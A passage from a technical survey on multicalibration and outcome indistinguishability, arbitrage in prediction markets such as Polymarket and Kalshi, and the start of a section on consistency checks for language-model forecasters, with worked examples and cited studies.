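The same gap exists between computable tests and computable gamblers. Vovk notes that for every computable strategy in a wide class of betting strategies, some computable forecaster can withstand it. No computable forecaster can withstand Hu and Shmaya's test, so no computable gambler with continuous stakes can match it. When the tester's simulation finishes on day 1,000,000, the tester can still check the forecasts for the first ten days, but a gambler can no longer bet on them.

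## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Many efficient tests are much easier to pass than Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test. If the cases come from a fixed distribution and each test checks an average over that distribution, a single predictor only moderately larger than the tests can pass a huge family of them.

This research began with concerns about fairness. A bank's predictions can be right on average for all its customers but wrong for particular groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a standard that covers many groups at once. The predictor gives each person $i$ a probability $p_i$ of some outcome, such as repaying a loan. The true probability, given all the information the predictor has, is $p_i^*$.

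### Each group as an exploiter

The weaker of two standards is multiaccuracy. A predictor is multiaccurate for a collection of groups, with error $\alpha$, if for every group $S$ in the collection

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p_i^* - p_i \mid i \in S\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

Each group corresponds to an exploiter who either buys a bet on every member at the predicted price or sells a bet on every member at that price. A bet bought at $p_i$ gains $p_i^* - p_i$ on average. Multiaccuracy therefore means that none of these exploiters can expect to gain more than $\alpha$ per bet.

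Suppose a bank predicts a 0.7 chance of repayment for each of 1,000 borrowers, and 700 of them repay. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, but 450 of the 500 urban borrowers repay and only 250 of the 500 rural borrowers do. An exploiter who buys a bet on every urban borrower at 0.7 each pays 350 and collects 450. An exploiter who sells a bet on every rural borrower at the same price collects 350 and pays out 250. Each gains 100, while an exploiter who bets on all 1,000 borrowers breaks even.

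Multicalibration also lets the exploiter look at the price before betting. It requires that, for every group $S$ and every predicted value $v$,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p_i^* \mid i \in S,\ p_i = v\,] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

except for values that only a very small share of the group receives. The table shows repayment rates for a bank whose predictions are calibrated overall and multiaccurate for both groups, but not multicalibrated. Each cell covers 250 borrowers.

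| | Predicted 0.3 | Predicted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban borrowers | 40% repay | 60% repay |
| Rural borrowers | 20% repay | 80% repay |

Among all borrowers with a prediction of 0.3, 30% repay, and among those with a prediction of 0.7, 70% do. The average prediction is 0.5 for both urban and rural borrowers, and half of each group repays. But 40% of the urban borrowers with a prediction of 0.3 repay, so an exploiter who buys bets only on them at that price gains 0.1 per bet on average.

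The collection can't include every possible group, because one such group is exactly the people who turn out to repay their loans, and an exploiter who bet on them would make a large profit from almost any predictor. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that a limited computation can pick out from data available in advance. One example is the collection of all groups defined by four attributes. Groups can overlap, and they don't have to involve race, sex or any other sensitive attribute.

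### Correcting the predictions

The algorithm for multiaccuracy starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone. It then looks for a group whose average prediction is off by more than $\alpha$, shifts its members' predictions by the size of the gap, and clips the results to $[0,1]$. It repeats this until no such group is left.

Correcting one group can spoil the average of another that overlaps with it, so it isn't obvious that the process ever stops. The proof that it does tracks the mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(p_i^* - p_i)^2]$. If the gap in group $S$ is $\delta = \mathbb{E}[p_i^* - p_i \mid i \in S]$, adding $\delta$ to every prediction in the group reduces the group's squared error by

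$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i^*-p_i)^2 - (p_i^*-p_i-\delta)^2 \mid i \in S\bigr] = 2\delta\cdot\delta - \delta^2 = \delta^2.$$

Cutting off at 0 and 1 can only reduce the error further, because the true probabilities lie in that range. If every group makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, each correction lowers the overall error by at least $\gamma\alpha^2$. The error starts at no more than 1/4 and can't fall below zero, so there are at most $1/(4\alpha^2\gamma)$ corrections. For groups of at least 10% of the population and an error of 0.05, that is 1,000 corrections, whether the collection contains a hundred groups or a billion. (This assumes that the algorithm knows each group's true average. With estimates from data, the bound is larger by a constant factor.)

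For multicalibration, the algorithm corrects slices of groups, such as the urban borrowers whose current prediction is near 0.3. A slice can be much smaller than its group, so each correction may improve the predictions less. The number of corrections is at most proportional to $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$, and the same calculation gives at most 400,000 corrections in the example.

The bound on corrections also limits the size of the finished predictor. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure size by the number of gates in a circuit, which is a network of simple logic operations. The circuit starts from 1/2 and goes through the corrections in order, adding each one if the person is in its group. It therefore contains one membership test per correction, plus some arithmetic. If each test takes at most $s$ gates, the predictor's size is at most proportional to $s/(\alpha^2\gamma)$ for multiaccuracy and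 $s/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ for multicalibration. With 1,000 corrections and tests of 10,000 gates, it needs about 10 million gates, plus those for the arithmetic.

The predictor is larger than any one of the tests by a factor that depends on the precision and the size of the smallest group, but not on the number of tests or how complicated the true probabilities are.

The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by four of them, but the natural logarithm of that number is about 18. The slices depend on earlier corrections, so an algorithm that keeps checking new slices against the same data may start to fit chance patterns in that data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding noise to the results of the checks, using methods from research on data privacy.

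The corrections don't make the predictions much less accurate either. A bank can start the algorithm from an existing model's predictions instead of 1/2. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the resulting predictions are multicalibrated and that their mean squared error is less than $6\alpha$ above the original model's.

### Real outcomes and simulated ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, generalised these standards from groups to arbitrary tests. Suppose a medical board has the files of past patients and a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. For each patient $i$, the board might see the real outcome $y_i$ or a simulated outcome $\tilde y_i$, which is 1 with the predicted probability $p_i$. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a family of tests if every test $A$ in the family satisfies

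$$\bigl|\Pr[A(i,y_i)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde y_i)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the test's advantage. Unlike in Fortnow and Vohra's tests, an output of 1 doesn't count as passing or failing. The predictor only has to make both kinds of outcome produce a 1 equally often.

Predictions can meet this standard and still be far from the true probabilities. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the other half certain to die, but no efficient computation can distinguish the two groups from their files. A prediction of 0.5 for everyone is then indistinguishable from the truth, just as 0.5 is a safe price for a bet on the next bit of a pseudorandom generator.

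Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access to the predictor. The table gives a sufficient predictor size for each level when tests have at most $s$ gates. At the fourth level, tests need time to read the predictor's code, so they may be as large as some fixed power of $d$ plus the code's length, where $d$ is the number of bits in a patient's file.

| Level | What the test receives besides the file and outcome | Sufficient size |
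|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample access | The prediction for this patient | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle access | Predictions for up to $q$ patients of its choice | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code access | The predictor's full code | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

No-access outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to multiaccuracy, apart from small changes in the tests and error margins. Each group gives a test that outputs 1 if the patient is in the group and the outcome is 1. The test's advantage is the group's average error multiplied by the group's share of the population. Conversely, each test gives two groups, the patients for whom it would output 1 if they survived and those for whom it would output 1 if they died. If the average error in each group is at most $\varepsilon/2$, the test's advantage is at most $\varepsilon$. A similar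 argument with rounded predictions shows that sample-access outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to multicalibration.

The correction algorithm works at all four levels. When a test has an advantage $\Delta$ above $\varepsilon$, the algorithm changes each prediction by $\tfrac{\Delta}{2}[A(i,1)-A(i,0)]$, with a sign that depends on which kind of outcome makes the test output 1 more often. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least $\tfrac34\varepsilon^2$, so there are at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, or 33 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

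Queries make the predictor much larger because each correction adds a test to the predictor's circuit. With sample access, the test uses only the current prediction for the same patient, which the circuit has already computed. If the test makes ten queries about other patients, the circuit needs ten copies of its previous version to answer them, and the next correction needs ten copies of that larger circuit. After 33 corrections, the predictor could be more than $10^{33}$ times as large as a test.

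### Tests that use the predictor's answers

Dwork and colleagues also show that some of this growth is probably unavoidable. Their example uses cliques, sets of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other. Researchers believe that counting cliques of size $k$ in a network of $n$ nodes takes time that grows like $n^{ck}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

In a simplified version, each case is a network and a number $j$, and the outcome depends on how many cliques of size $j$ the network contains. A test can check this outcome without doing the whole count. For each node, it queries the predictor about cliques of size $j-1$ among that node's neighbours, then adds up the answers and divides by $j$, because every clique of size $j$ is counted once for each of its nodes. The first test ensures that the predictor is right about the smallest cliques, so the test for the next size can rely on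 those answers, and so on up to size $k$. The predictor may still be wrong about a few networks, so the actual tests work out the answer for any network from the answers for random ones.

Each test runs in time about $n^3$, but if counting is that hard, no predictor that runs much faster than $n^{ck}$ can keep all the tests' advantages below $1/(100k)$. The exponent in the predictor's running time therefore has to grow at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, while the construction gives an exponent proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Dwork and colleagues prove this lower bound for oracle access. A test that has the predictor's code can run it to answer the same queries, so the bound also holds for code access if the tests have enough time.

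A second result assumes only that randomised polynomial-time procedures can't solve every problem in PSPACE. It gives polynomial-time tests that no polynomial-time predictor can pass, but $\varepsilon$ must be much smaller and generating the outcomes takes a great deal of computation.

These tests are powerful because the auditor can choose its queries after seeing the case. If it has to make all its queries beforehand and keep only a short summary of the answers, oracle access is no stronger than sample access. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of the risk-scoring software used in courts should at least be able to query it, since a record of past predictions allows only weaker tests.

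The factoring test is consistent with the modest sizes at the first two levels because it checks all the bits of the factors together, whereas these tests check one outcome bit at a time.

### One predictor for many decisions

Suppose one lender gains 10 on each loan that is repaid and loses 20 on each default, so it should lend when the probability of repayment is above 2/3. If the bank in the first example predicts 0.7 for everyone, this lender makes all 1,000 loans and earns 1,000. With multicalibrated predictions of 0.9 for urban and 0.5 for rural borrowers, it would lend only to urban borrowers and earn 3,500. A second lender, which loses only 5 on a default, could use the same predictions and would correctly lend to everyone.

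*Omnipredictors* (2021) proves a general version of this. The result applies to a class of simple decision rules and any loss function that is convex and changes gradually with the action. An agent that treats multicalibrated predictions as true probabilities and takes the best action for each will do almost as well as the best rule in the class for that loss. The predictor can be trained without knowing the loss function.

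The proof applies multicalibration to the people who receive the same prediction $v$. Among them, no rule in the class is noticeably correlated with the outcome, so a rule that treats them differently gains almost nothing over giving them all that rule's average action. And no single action does better for the whole set than the best action at probability $v$.

According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), a later version of the theorem requires only multiaccuracy and overall calibration, and also covers nonconvex losses. The table of urban and rural borrowers shows why these weaker conditions can be enough. If a lender with a threshold of 0.35 knew both the prediction and the location, it would lend to urban borrowers whose prediction is 0.3, because 40% of them repay. But the predictions only have to do as well as rules based on location alone. Half of each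 group repays, so no such rule does better than following the predictions.

The number of loss functions has little effect on the calibration part of the guarantee, which *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) reduces to errors above and below thresholds. If predictions take only 100 different values, at most 101 thresholds give different results, however many loss functions there are.

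### Agreement without full Bayesian reasoning

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesians have the same prior and their probabilities for a claim are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces the Bayesians with forecasters who only have to meet calibration conditions that efficient algorithms can satisfy.

Suppose two forecasters take turns announcing probabilities for the same events. The first announces $a$ and the second then announces $b$, and $b$ is calibrated even among the cases where the first has just said $a$. If $y$ is the outcome, then

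$$\mathbb{E}[(a-y)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(b-y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2],$$

because the remaining term, $2(a-b)(b-y)$, averages zero. Each disagreement therefore lowers the squared error by the average squared difference between the two announcements.

A calibrated forecaster starts with a mean squared error of at most 0.25. If the two forecasters' predictions differ by more than 0.1 in over 10% of cases, the next announcement lowers the error by more than 0.001, so they can disagree this much at most 250 times. The forecasters don't need a shared prior, or any prior at all.

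Two forecasters may still agree on a poor forecast. Suppose each knows the result of a different fair coin toss, and the event is that the two results differ. Both announce 0.5 and agree immediately, although together they know whether the event occurred.

### Telling two sources apart

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) uses multicalibration to strengthen several classic results in complexity theory, including the hardcore lemma. This lemma says that any function that is somewhat hard for small circuits to compute has a sizeable set of inputs on which small circuits can do little better than guess its value.

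In 2025 Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions Through Multicalibration*, applied it to a basic problem in statistics. A test receives $k$ independent samples, all from source $X_0$ or all from source $X_1$, and has to tell which. With unlimited computation, the number of samples it needs is proportional to $1/d_H^2$, where $d_H$ is the Hellinger distance:

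$$d_H^2=\tfrac12\sum_x\Bigl(\sqrt{\Pr[X_0=x]}-\sqrt{\Pr[X_1=x]}\Bigr)^2.$$

A small circuit may need far more samples, because it can't detect every difference between the sources. Marcussen and colleagues prove that there are substitute sources $\tilde X_0$ and $\tilde X_1$ that small circuits can't distinguish from the originals, and that an efficient test needs a number of samples proportional to $1/d_H^2$, where $d_H$ is measured between the substitutes.

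To build the substitutes, they take a multicalibrated predictor of which source a sample came from and sort the samples into types by its prediction. They make the two substitutes identical within each type, so only a sample's type helps tell them apart. The best test therefore computes the ratio of each sample's type probabilities under the two sources and multiplies these ratios across samples. For example, if there are two types and the first makes up 40% of samples from one source and 60% from the other, $d_H^2$ is about 0.02 and the test needs on the order of 50 samples.

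The substitutes are indistinguishable from the sources to circuits of size $s$, but the test that tells the sources apart is larger, with a size of about $sk/\varepsilon^6$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $s$. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) reduced $\varepsilon^6$ to $\varepsilon^2$ by using multiaccuracy and overall calibration instead of multicalibration. They then closed the gap in size with a predictor whose simulated outcomes are indistinguishable from real ones even to tests larger than the predictor.

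### Withstanding larger tests

In complexity theory, a multiaccurate predictor is called a simulator, because its simulated outcomes are hard to distinguish from real ones. A 2009 theorem by Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan guarantees a simulator of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ against all tests of size $s$. Two arguments in their paper, and one in a later paper, seemed to show that the simulator must always be larger than the tests.

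Dwork and Tankala avoid these arguments by changing what comes first. Their theorem, in the form given in Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, starts with any function $g$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each string of $n$ bits, any power $k$ and any error $\varepsilon$. It states that there are a size

$$n \le s \le n^{\,k^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$$

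and a simulator of at most that size, such that no test of size up to $s^k$ has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The test receives one random string together with either its real outcome or a simulated one.

The theorem doesn't assume that any problem is hard, and $g$ can be as complicated as we like. It also holds for other distributions and families of tests. But the size $s$ depends on $g$. The earlier counterexamples fix the simulator's size first and then choose a function slightly too hard for it, so that a somewhat larger test can compute the function and tell the simulator apart from it. If the function is chosen first, a different simulator size may work.

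The proof uses the correction algorithm with a limit on test size that grows with the simulator. It starts with a tiny simulator and allows tests up to the $k$th power of the simulator's size. If a test succeeds, the algorithm builds it into the simulator, which becomes much larger, and the limit rises to the $k$th power of the new size. As before, at most 33 tests can succeed when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so at some stage no permitted test succeeds.

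That stage may come very late. For $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Dwork and Tankala's theorem shows only that $s$ is between $n$ and $n^{10^{300}}$. The upper limit is polynomial in $n$, but no computer could run a circuit close to that size. The theorem guarantees that some budget in this range would work for the agent's world, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find that budget or the simulator. So an agent can't choose a budget and expect to withstand exploiters with the square of that budget.

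A related result may be more relevant to machine learning. Dwork and Tankala cite a 2024 paper showing that a neural network with the lowest possible squared error for its size is automatically multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. The reason is similar. The error can't drop sharply many times as the network grows.

### More than two outcomes

Predictors for outcomes with many possible values can require far more computation. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) proves that if outcomes are strings of $\ell$ bits, the computation needed for multicalibration, or for multiaccuracy combined with full calibration, has to grow doubly exponentially with $\ell$. A weaker condition, which checks calibration only against a chosen set of weighting functions, is enough for the paper's own results. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026)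 uses the same condition, together with multiaccuracy, to extend the hardcore lemma to many possible outcomes. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists efficient and meaningful forms of calibration for many possible outcomes, and for generative models, among the open questions.

### Small groups and hidden violations

All these guarantees hold on average over a distribution. Suppose a predictor assigns a repayment probability of 0 to one borrower in 200, and all of these borrowers repay. A test that singles them out has an advantage of only 0.005, so the predictor can still satisfy outcome indistinguishability with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. But an exploiter that can choose whom to bet on could buy bets on these borrowers for nothing, and each bet would pay 1. The guarantees can also fail if the mix of borrowers changes. Defensive forecasting avoids this second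 problem because it doesn't assume a fixed distribution, and *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) develops methods for that sequential setting.

Small errors can also add up over many cases. Dwork and colleagues show that if no test of a single case has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, a test of $m$ independent cases has an advantage of at most $m\varepsilon$. To keep the advantage below 0.1 for tests of 100 cases, it is enough to keep it below 0.001 for each case. (The single-case tests need oracle access and some real samples to practise on.)

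The bound on corrections also doesn't limit the time needed to find each one. The basic algorithm checks every group in turn, which is feasible for 63 million groups but not for all groups that a circuit of 1,000 gates can define. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, in general, finding a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning, where a learner must find a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance whenever some rule in a given class does noticeably better than chance. Fast methods exist for some classes, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case time grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

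An exploiter that starts with no more information than the agent also has to search for a mispriced group, so an error that is too hard for the agent to find may also be too hard for exploiters with similar computing power to find. But an exploiter that already knows of such a group can exploit the error without searching.

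## Arbitrage in prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade bets that pay 1 dollar if an event happens, and observers often read the price of a bet as the event's probability. The market can therefore be treated as the agent, although no single person sets its prices. Arbitrage, a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices, is then a Dutch book against the market. The traders whose offers the exploiter accepts share the loss.

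### Inconsistent prices

Suppose an election has three candidates, and the cheapest available bets on them cost 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, with each bet paying 1 if its candidate wins. An exploiter who buys all three pays 0.95 and collects 1. If buyers instead offer prices that add up to 1.05, the exploiter can bet against every candidate. The three "no" bets cost 3 − 1.05 = 1.95 and exactly two of them win, so the gain is again 0.05. The total gain is limited because a market has only so many offers at these prices, whereas de Finetti's agent accepts any stake at its posted price.

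Prices can also conflict across separate questions. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) looks at basketball bets on Polymarket, a large online prediction market. Suppose a bet that team A will win costs 0.62, and a bet that team B won't lose by two or more points costs 0.37. An exploiter who buys both pays 0.99. At least one bet must win, and both win if A wins by one point. The prices are logically inconsistent because they imply a 63% chance that A wins by two or more points but only a 62% chance that A wins at all.

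### Matching bets on logical formulas

An exchange could let people bet on any logical combination of events and look for sets of orders that it can fill without risk. For example, it might receive offers to sell a bet on rain with wind for 0.20 and a bet on rain without wind for 0.10, along with a bid of 0.40 for a bet on rain. No two of these orders match, but the exchange can fill all three together and keep the difference of 0.10.

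Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues (2003) showed in *Betting Boolean-Style* that how hard it is to find such matches depends on the number of basic events and on whether the exchange may fill part of an order. In the table, $n$ is the total length of the orders.

| | About $\log n$ events | Up to $n$ events |
|---|---|---|
| Partial filling allowed | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| All or nothing | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

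With few events, a linear program can find the fraction of each order to fill.

A single order shows why the problem becomes hard with more events. If someone bids 0.50 for a bet on a formula $\varphi$, the exchange can safely accept only if $\varphi$ can never be true. Deciding this is co-NP-complete, since deciding whether $\varphi$ can be true is NP-complete. Nobody would knowingly bid 0.50 on a contradiction, so Fortnow and colleagues also give a version with two bids on claims that can each be true, but can both be true only if $\varphi$ can.

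All-or-nothing orders add a second difficulty, because the exchange must choose a set of orders and then make sure that no outcome would cost it money. Even if it guesses the right set, it may have no efficient way to confirm this. The problem stays $\Sigma_2^p$-complete even when every bet joins only three events with "and" and all the prices are the same. These are worst-case results, however, and many real sets of orders may be easy to match.

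### Market makers that correct their own prices

When traders can bet on very many things, there may be nobody to take the other side of a bet. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) contrasts matching, which may find no trades at all, with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The standard design is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If the program has sold $q_i$ bets on each of several exclusive outcomes, a trader pays the change in

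$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_i e^{q_i/b},$$

and the current price of outcome $i$ is $e^{q_i/b}/\sum_j e^{q_j/b}$. These prices always add up to 1. The constant $b$ sets how many bets it takes to move them.

Running a separate market for each question is easy, but nothing keeps the prices of related questions consistent. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of Duke and Cornell in the 2010 American college basketball tournament. The two teams could only meet in the fifth round, so at most one could win five games. Suppose each team has a separate market with $b = 100$, and the price of a bet on it winning five games is 0.6. An exploiter can sell about 40.5 bets on each team for 44.6 in total, which pushes both prices down to 0.5. Since at most one team can win five games, the exploiter pays out at most 40.5 and gains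 at least 4.1.

Kroer and colleagues show that the largest guaranteed profit equals a distance from the current prices to the nearest coherent ones. For Hanson's rule, this distance is $b$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. De Bona and Molinari found similar matches for other measures of incoherence. In a prediction market, the profit is limited even without a cap on stakes, because the exploiter's own trades make the prices coherent.

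A single market over the outcomes would prevent such errors, but the tournament has 63 games and $2^{63}$ possible outcomes. Computing exact prices can be #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) warns that traders may exploit the errors in approximate prices and cause the market maker a large or even infinite loss.

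Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock's *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* describes a compromise in which a program runs simple markets and exploits its own pricing mistakes. The program searches for prices that violate known constraints and makes the trades that correct them. In an example from *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (2021), a bet that a number will fall in some range costs 0.5, while bets on the two halves of the range cost 0.6 together. The program buys the first bet and sells the other two until the prices agree, then passes the proceeds on to the trader. For range bets like these, enforcing a suitable set of constraints removes all arbitrage.

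In general, some arbitrage remains. Suppose at most one of three teams can win a title, but the program only checks that the prices of any two teams add up to no more than 1. Prices of 0.5 for each team pass every check, although they add up to 1.5. Kroer and colleagues' method can find this error because it uses integer programming, which allows only outcomes where each claim is true or false. It repeatedly uses a solver to find the outcome that would bring the prices closest to coherence, and mixes these outcomes to approach the nearest coherent prices. The solver can take exponential time, so Kroer and colleagues suggest running the faster checks first.

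They tested the method on about 88,000 trades in 5,000 kinds of bet from a play-money market that Yahoo ran for the 2010 tournament. Once the full search became fast enough to use, its prices were more accurate than those from constraint generation alone. Even before that, the solver could quickly identify which bets the completed games had settled, and this also improved the forecasts. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes a public market they ran in 2012 using the constraint-generation system, where people could choose among millions of predictions.

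### Profits on Polymarket

Polymarket has no central program that keeps its prices consistent. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) studied Polymarket markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. These contained 17,218 yes-or-no questions, of which 8,559 belonged to 1,578 groups of mutually exclusive outcomes.

To find related markets, the researchers compared pairs with the same topic and closing date. They asked a language model to list every combination of answers that could be true. Two unrelated markets with four outcomes each have 16 possible combinations, so a shorter list indicates a logical link. The model flagged 1,576 of the 46,360 pairs of political markets that closed on the day of the 2024 US election. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers kept 13 after reading them. One of these pairs combined a market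 on who would win the popular vote with a market on whether the winner of the popular vote would become president.

From the trading records, they estimated that exploiters made about 40 million dollars:

| Source of the inconsistency | Profit (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one question | 10.6 |
| Exclusive outcomes in one group | 29.0 |
| Related markets | 0.1 |

Nearly all of this arbitrage required only addition. The figure for related markets is probably too low, because the search covered only pairs that closed on the same day and met a strict definition. The most successful account made 2.0 million dollars in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts together made 8.2 million dollars, about a fifth of the total.

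Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter criteria to the same year and found only $291,424 in arbitrage profit. Saguillo and colleagues had grouped each account's trades over about an hour. Gebele and colleagues instead required a trader to buy a complete set of bets within ten minutes, or to buy "no" bets and convert them through a Polymarket tool within about ten seconds. They also excluded profits from trading "yes" against "no" on a single question, because Polymarket treats an offer to buy "yes" at 0.40 as an offer to sell "no" at 0.60. In a week of data with 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between the two sides, all of which looked like data errors.

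The lower figure is the better estimate of risk-free profit. Someone who buys "yes" at 0.40 and "no" at 0.50 half an hour later ends up with a sure gain, but could have lost money before the second purchase. Still, the stricter criteria must miss some exploiters who assembled their sets slowly. Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million of profit in their full data, which cover markets listed up to the end of 2025. They left out another $382,000 that three accounts made within seven minutes, because the trades looked more like coordinated transfers than arbitrage. Ten accounts made about three quarters of the profit from conversions.

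### Waiting for settlement

The traders in logical induction can hold a bet forever at no cost, but real exploiters have other uses for their money. For months in 2025, a bet on Polymarket that Jesus Christ would not return that year cost about $0.96 per $1 of payout. Buyers could expect a gain of about 4.2%, but they had to lock up their money until the market settled. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, model the price as the probability of winning multiplied by a discount factor that shrinks as the wait gets longer. They estimate from nearly certain bets that traders require a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year.

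Prices of 0.96 for "no" and 0.04 for "yes" are coherent, but 0.04 is presumably higher than the probability most traders gave the event. When there are several mutually exclusive outcomes, the delay before settlement can also sustain incoherent prices. If "yes" bets on all the outcomes cost 0.97 in total and the set pays 1 in a year, buying it earns only about 3%.

Polymarket's conversion tool removes much of this delay, but only for "no" bets. A trader who holds "no" bets on all three candidates can exchange them for 2 dollars at once, while a trader with all three "yes" bets has to wait. In order-book data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which "yes" bets were too cheap after fees, but only 36 in which "no" bets were. This fits the explanation that the delay discourages traders from exploiting mispriced bets, although traders may also price the two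 kinds of bet differently.

Exchanges can weaken this protection by paying interest. Polymarket pays 4% a year on some long-running bets, and its competitor Kalshi pays interest on collateral. Prices of near-certain bets stay closer to 1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but the two exchanges differ in many other ways, so interest may not be the reason.

### Fees, unfilled orders and the search for related questions

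Fees protect a market from any exploiter whose gain would be smaller than the fee. Polymarket charged no trading fees in the periods that Saguillo et al. and Cheng et al. studied. On Futuur, a smaller exchange, fees cancelled out the profit from many visible price differences.

An exploiter must also fill several orders separately, and prices can change between them. In the election example, it might buy the first two bets for 0.75 and then find that the third has risen from 0.20 to 0.30. The full set now costs 1.05, so completing it guarantees a loss of 0.05, while stopping leaves the exploiter with an ordinary gamble.

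Even when every order goes through, there may be little to buy. Cheng and colleagues examined 75 million order-book snapshots from 173 basketball games in early 2026 and found 290 usable gaps between related questions. The median return was 1.01%, equivalent to paying 99 cents for a sure dollar. With a limit of $100 per gap, an exploiter who caught all of them would have made $560. In 77% of the gaps, there weren't enough bets on offer to spend the full $100.

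Finding related questions is harder when they are on different exchanges. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared about 100,000 events on ten exchanges. For each event, they retrieved the 20 most similar descriptions on other exchanges and had a language model compare the rules. The search used about 200 million tokens (pieces of text) and found that about 6% of the events had a logically related counterpart. Even in the most active of these markets, prices typically deviated from consistency by 2% to 4% after trading costs.

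A small difference in settlement rules can make an apparently sure profit risky. Kalshi and Polymarket both offered bets on the highest temperature in New York, but one used readings from Central Park and the other from LaGuardia Airport. Both the matching system and a human checker missed the difference. Before the 2024 US presidential election, prices for a Trump victory on the two exchanges differed by about 0.03 on average. Polymarket would settle when news organisations called the race, and Kalshi at the inauguration. An exploiter with "yes" on Polymarket and "no" on Kalshi would have lost both bets if the media had named another winner and Trump had still taken office.

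Delay alone doesn't seem to explain all the price gaps between exchanges. In a simulation, a trader who always picked the pair with the highest apparent annual return and held it until settlement multiplied their money about thirteenfold in 800 days. But this strategy also favours pairs that were wrongly matched as equivalent, and the simulation placed no real orders.

### Automated traders

Price gaps that exploiters can close immediately now often disappear within seconds. Cheng and colleagues found that gaps between related basketball questions lasted a median of 16 seconds, but they checked prices only every four or five seconds and so missed the briefest gaps. Across Polymarket, the median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to $0.20 in late 2024 and 2025, and to $0.08 by early 2026. Growing competition would explain this decline, but the mix of markets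 also changed, and neither study isolates the effect of automated traders.

Many other gaps last much longer. Gebele and colleagues found that 366 of the 624 gaps they timed in sampled hours of 2026 lasted at least 50 minutes. The rest lasted a median of about 16 seconds. Faster software can't shorten the wait for settlement, which may be why so many sets of "yes" bets stay too cheap.

Language models could make related questions easier to find. In *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets*, Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025) used a language model to propose 5,667 links between Kalshi contracts. The prices of linked contracts moved together somewhat more than those of similar unlinked ones. But many of the links are loose, such as shared exposure to economic policy, and only a strict logical link can guarantee a profit.

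Changing the exchange's rules may improve coherence more than adding faster traders. Gebele and colleagues built a prototype of a conversion that Polymarket lacks, which would let a trader exchange a full set of "yes" bets for cash immediately. It costs only slightly more to run than the existing tool, but Polymarket would first have to finalize the list of possible outcomes for each market.

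## Consistency checks on language models that forecast

Language models make forecasts, and anyone can treat their probabilities as prices. If a model gives two rival parties a 60% chance each of winning the same election, we know it has made a mistake before the result is in. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing AI systems this way on tasks where people can no longer judge whether the answers are correct. It found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke even simple rules, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

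### Generating related questions

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) automated these tests. It started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the events took place after the tested models' training data ended, and the researchers knew the outcomes.

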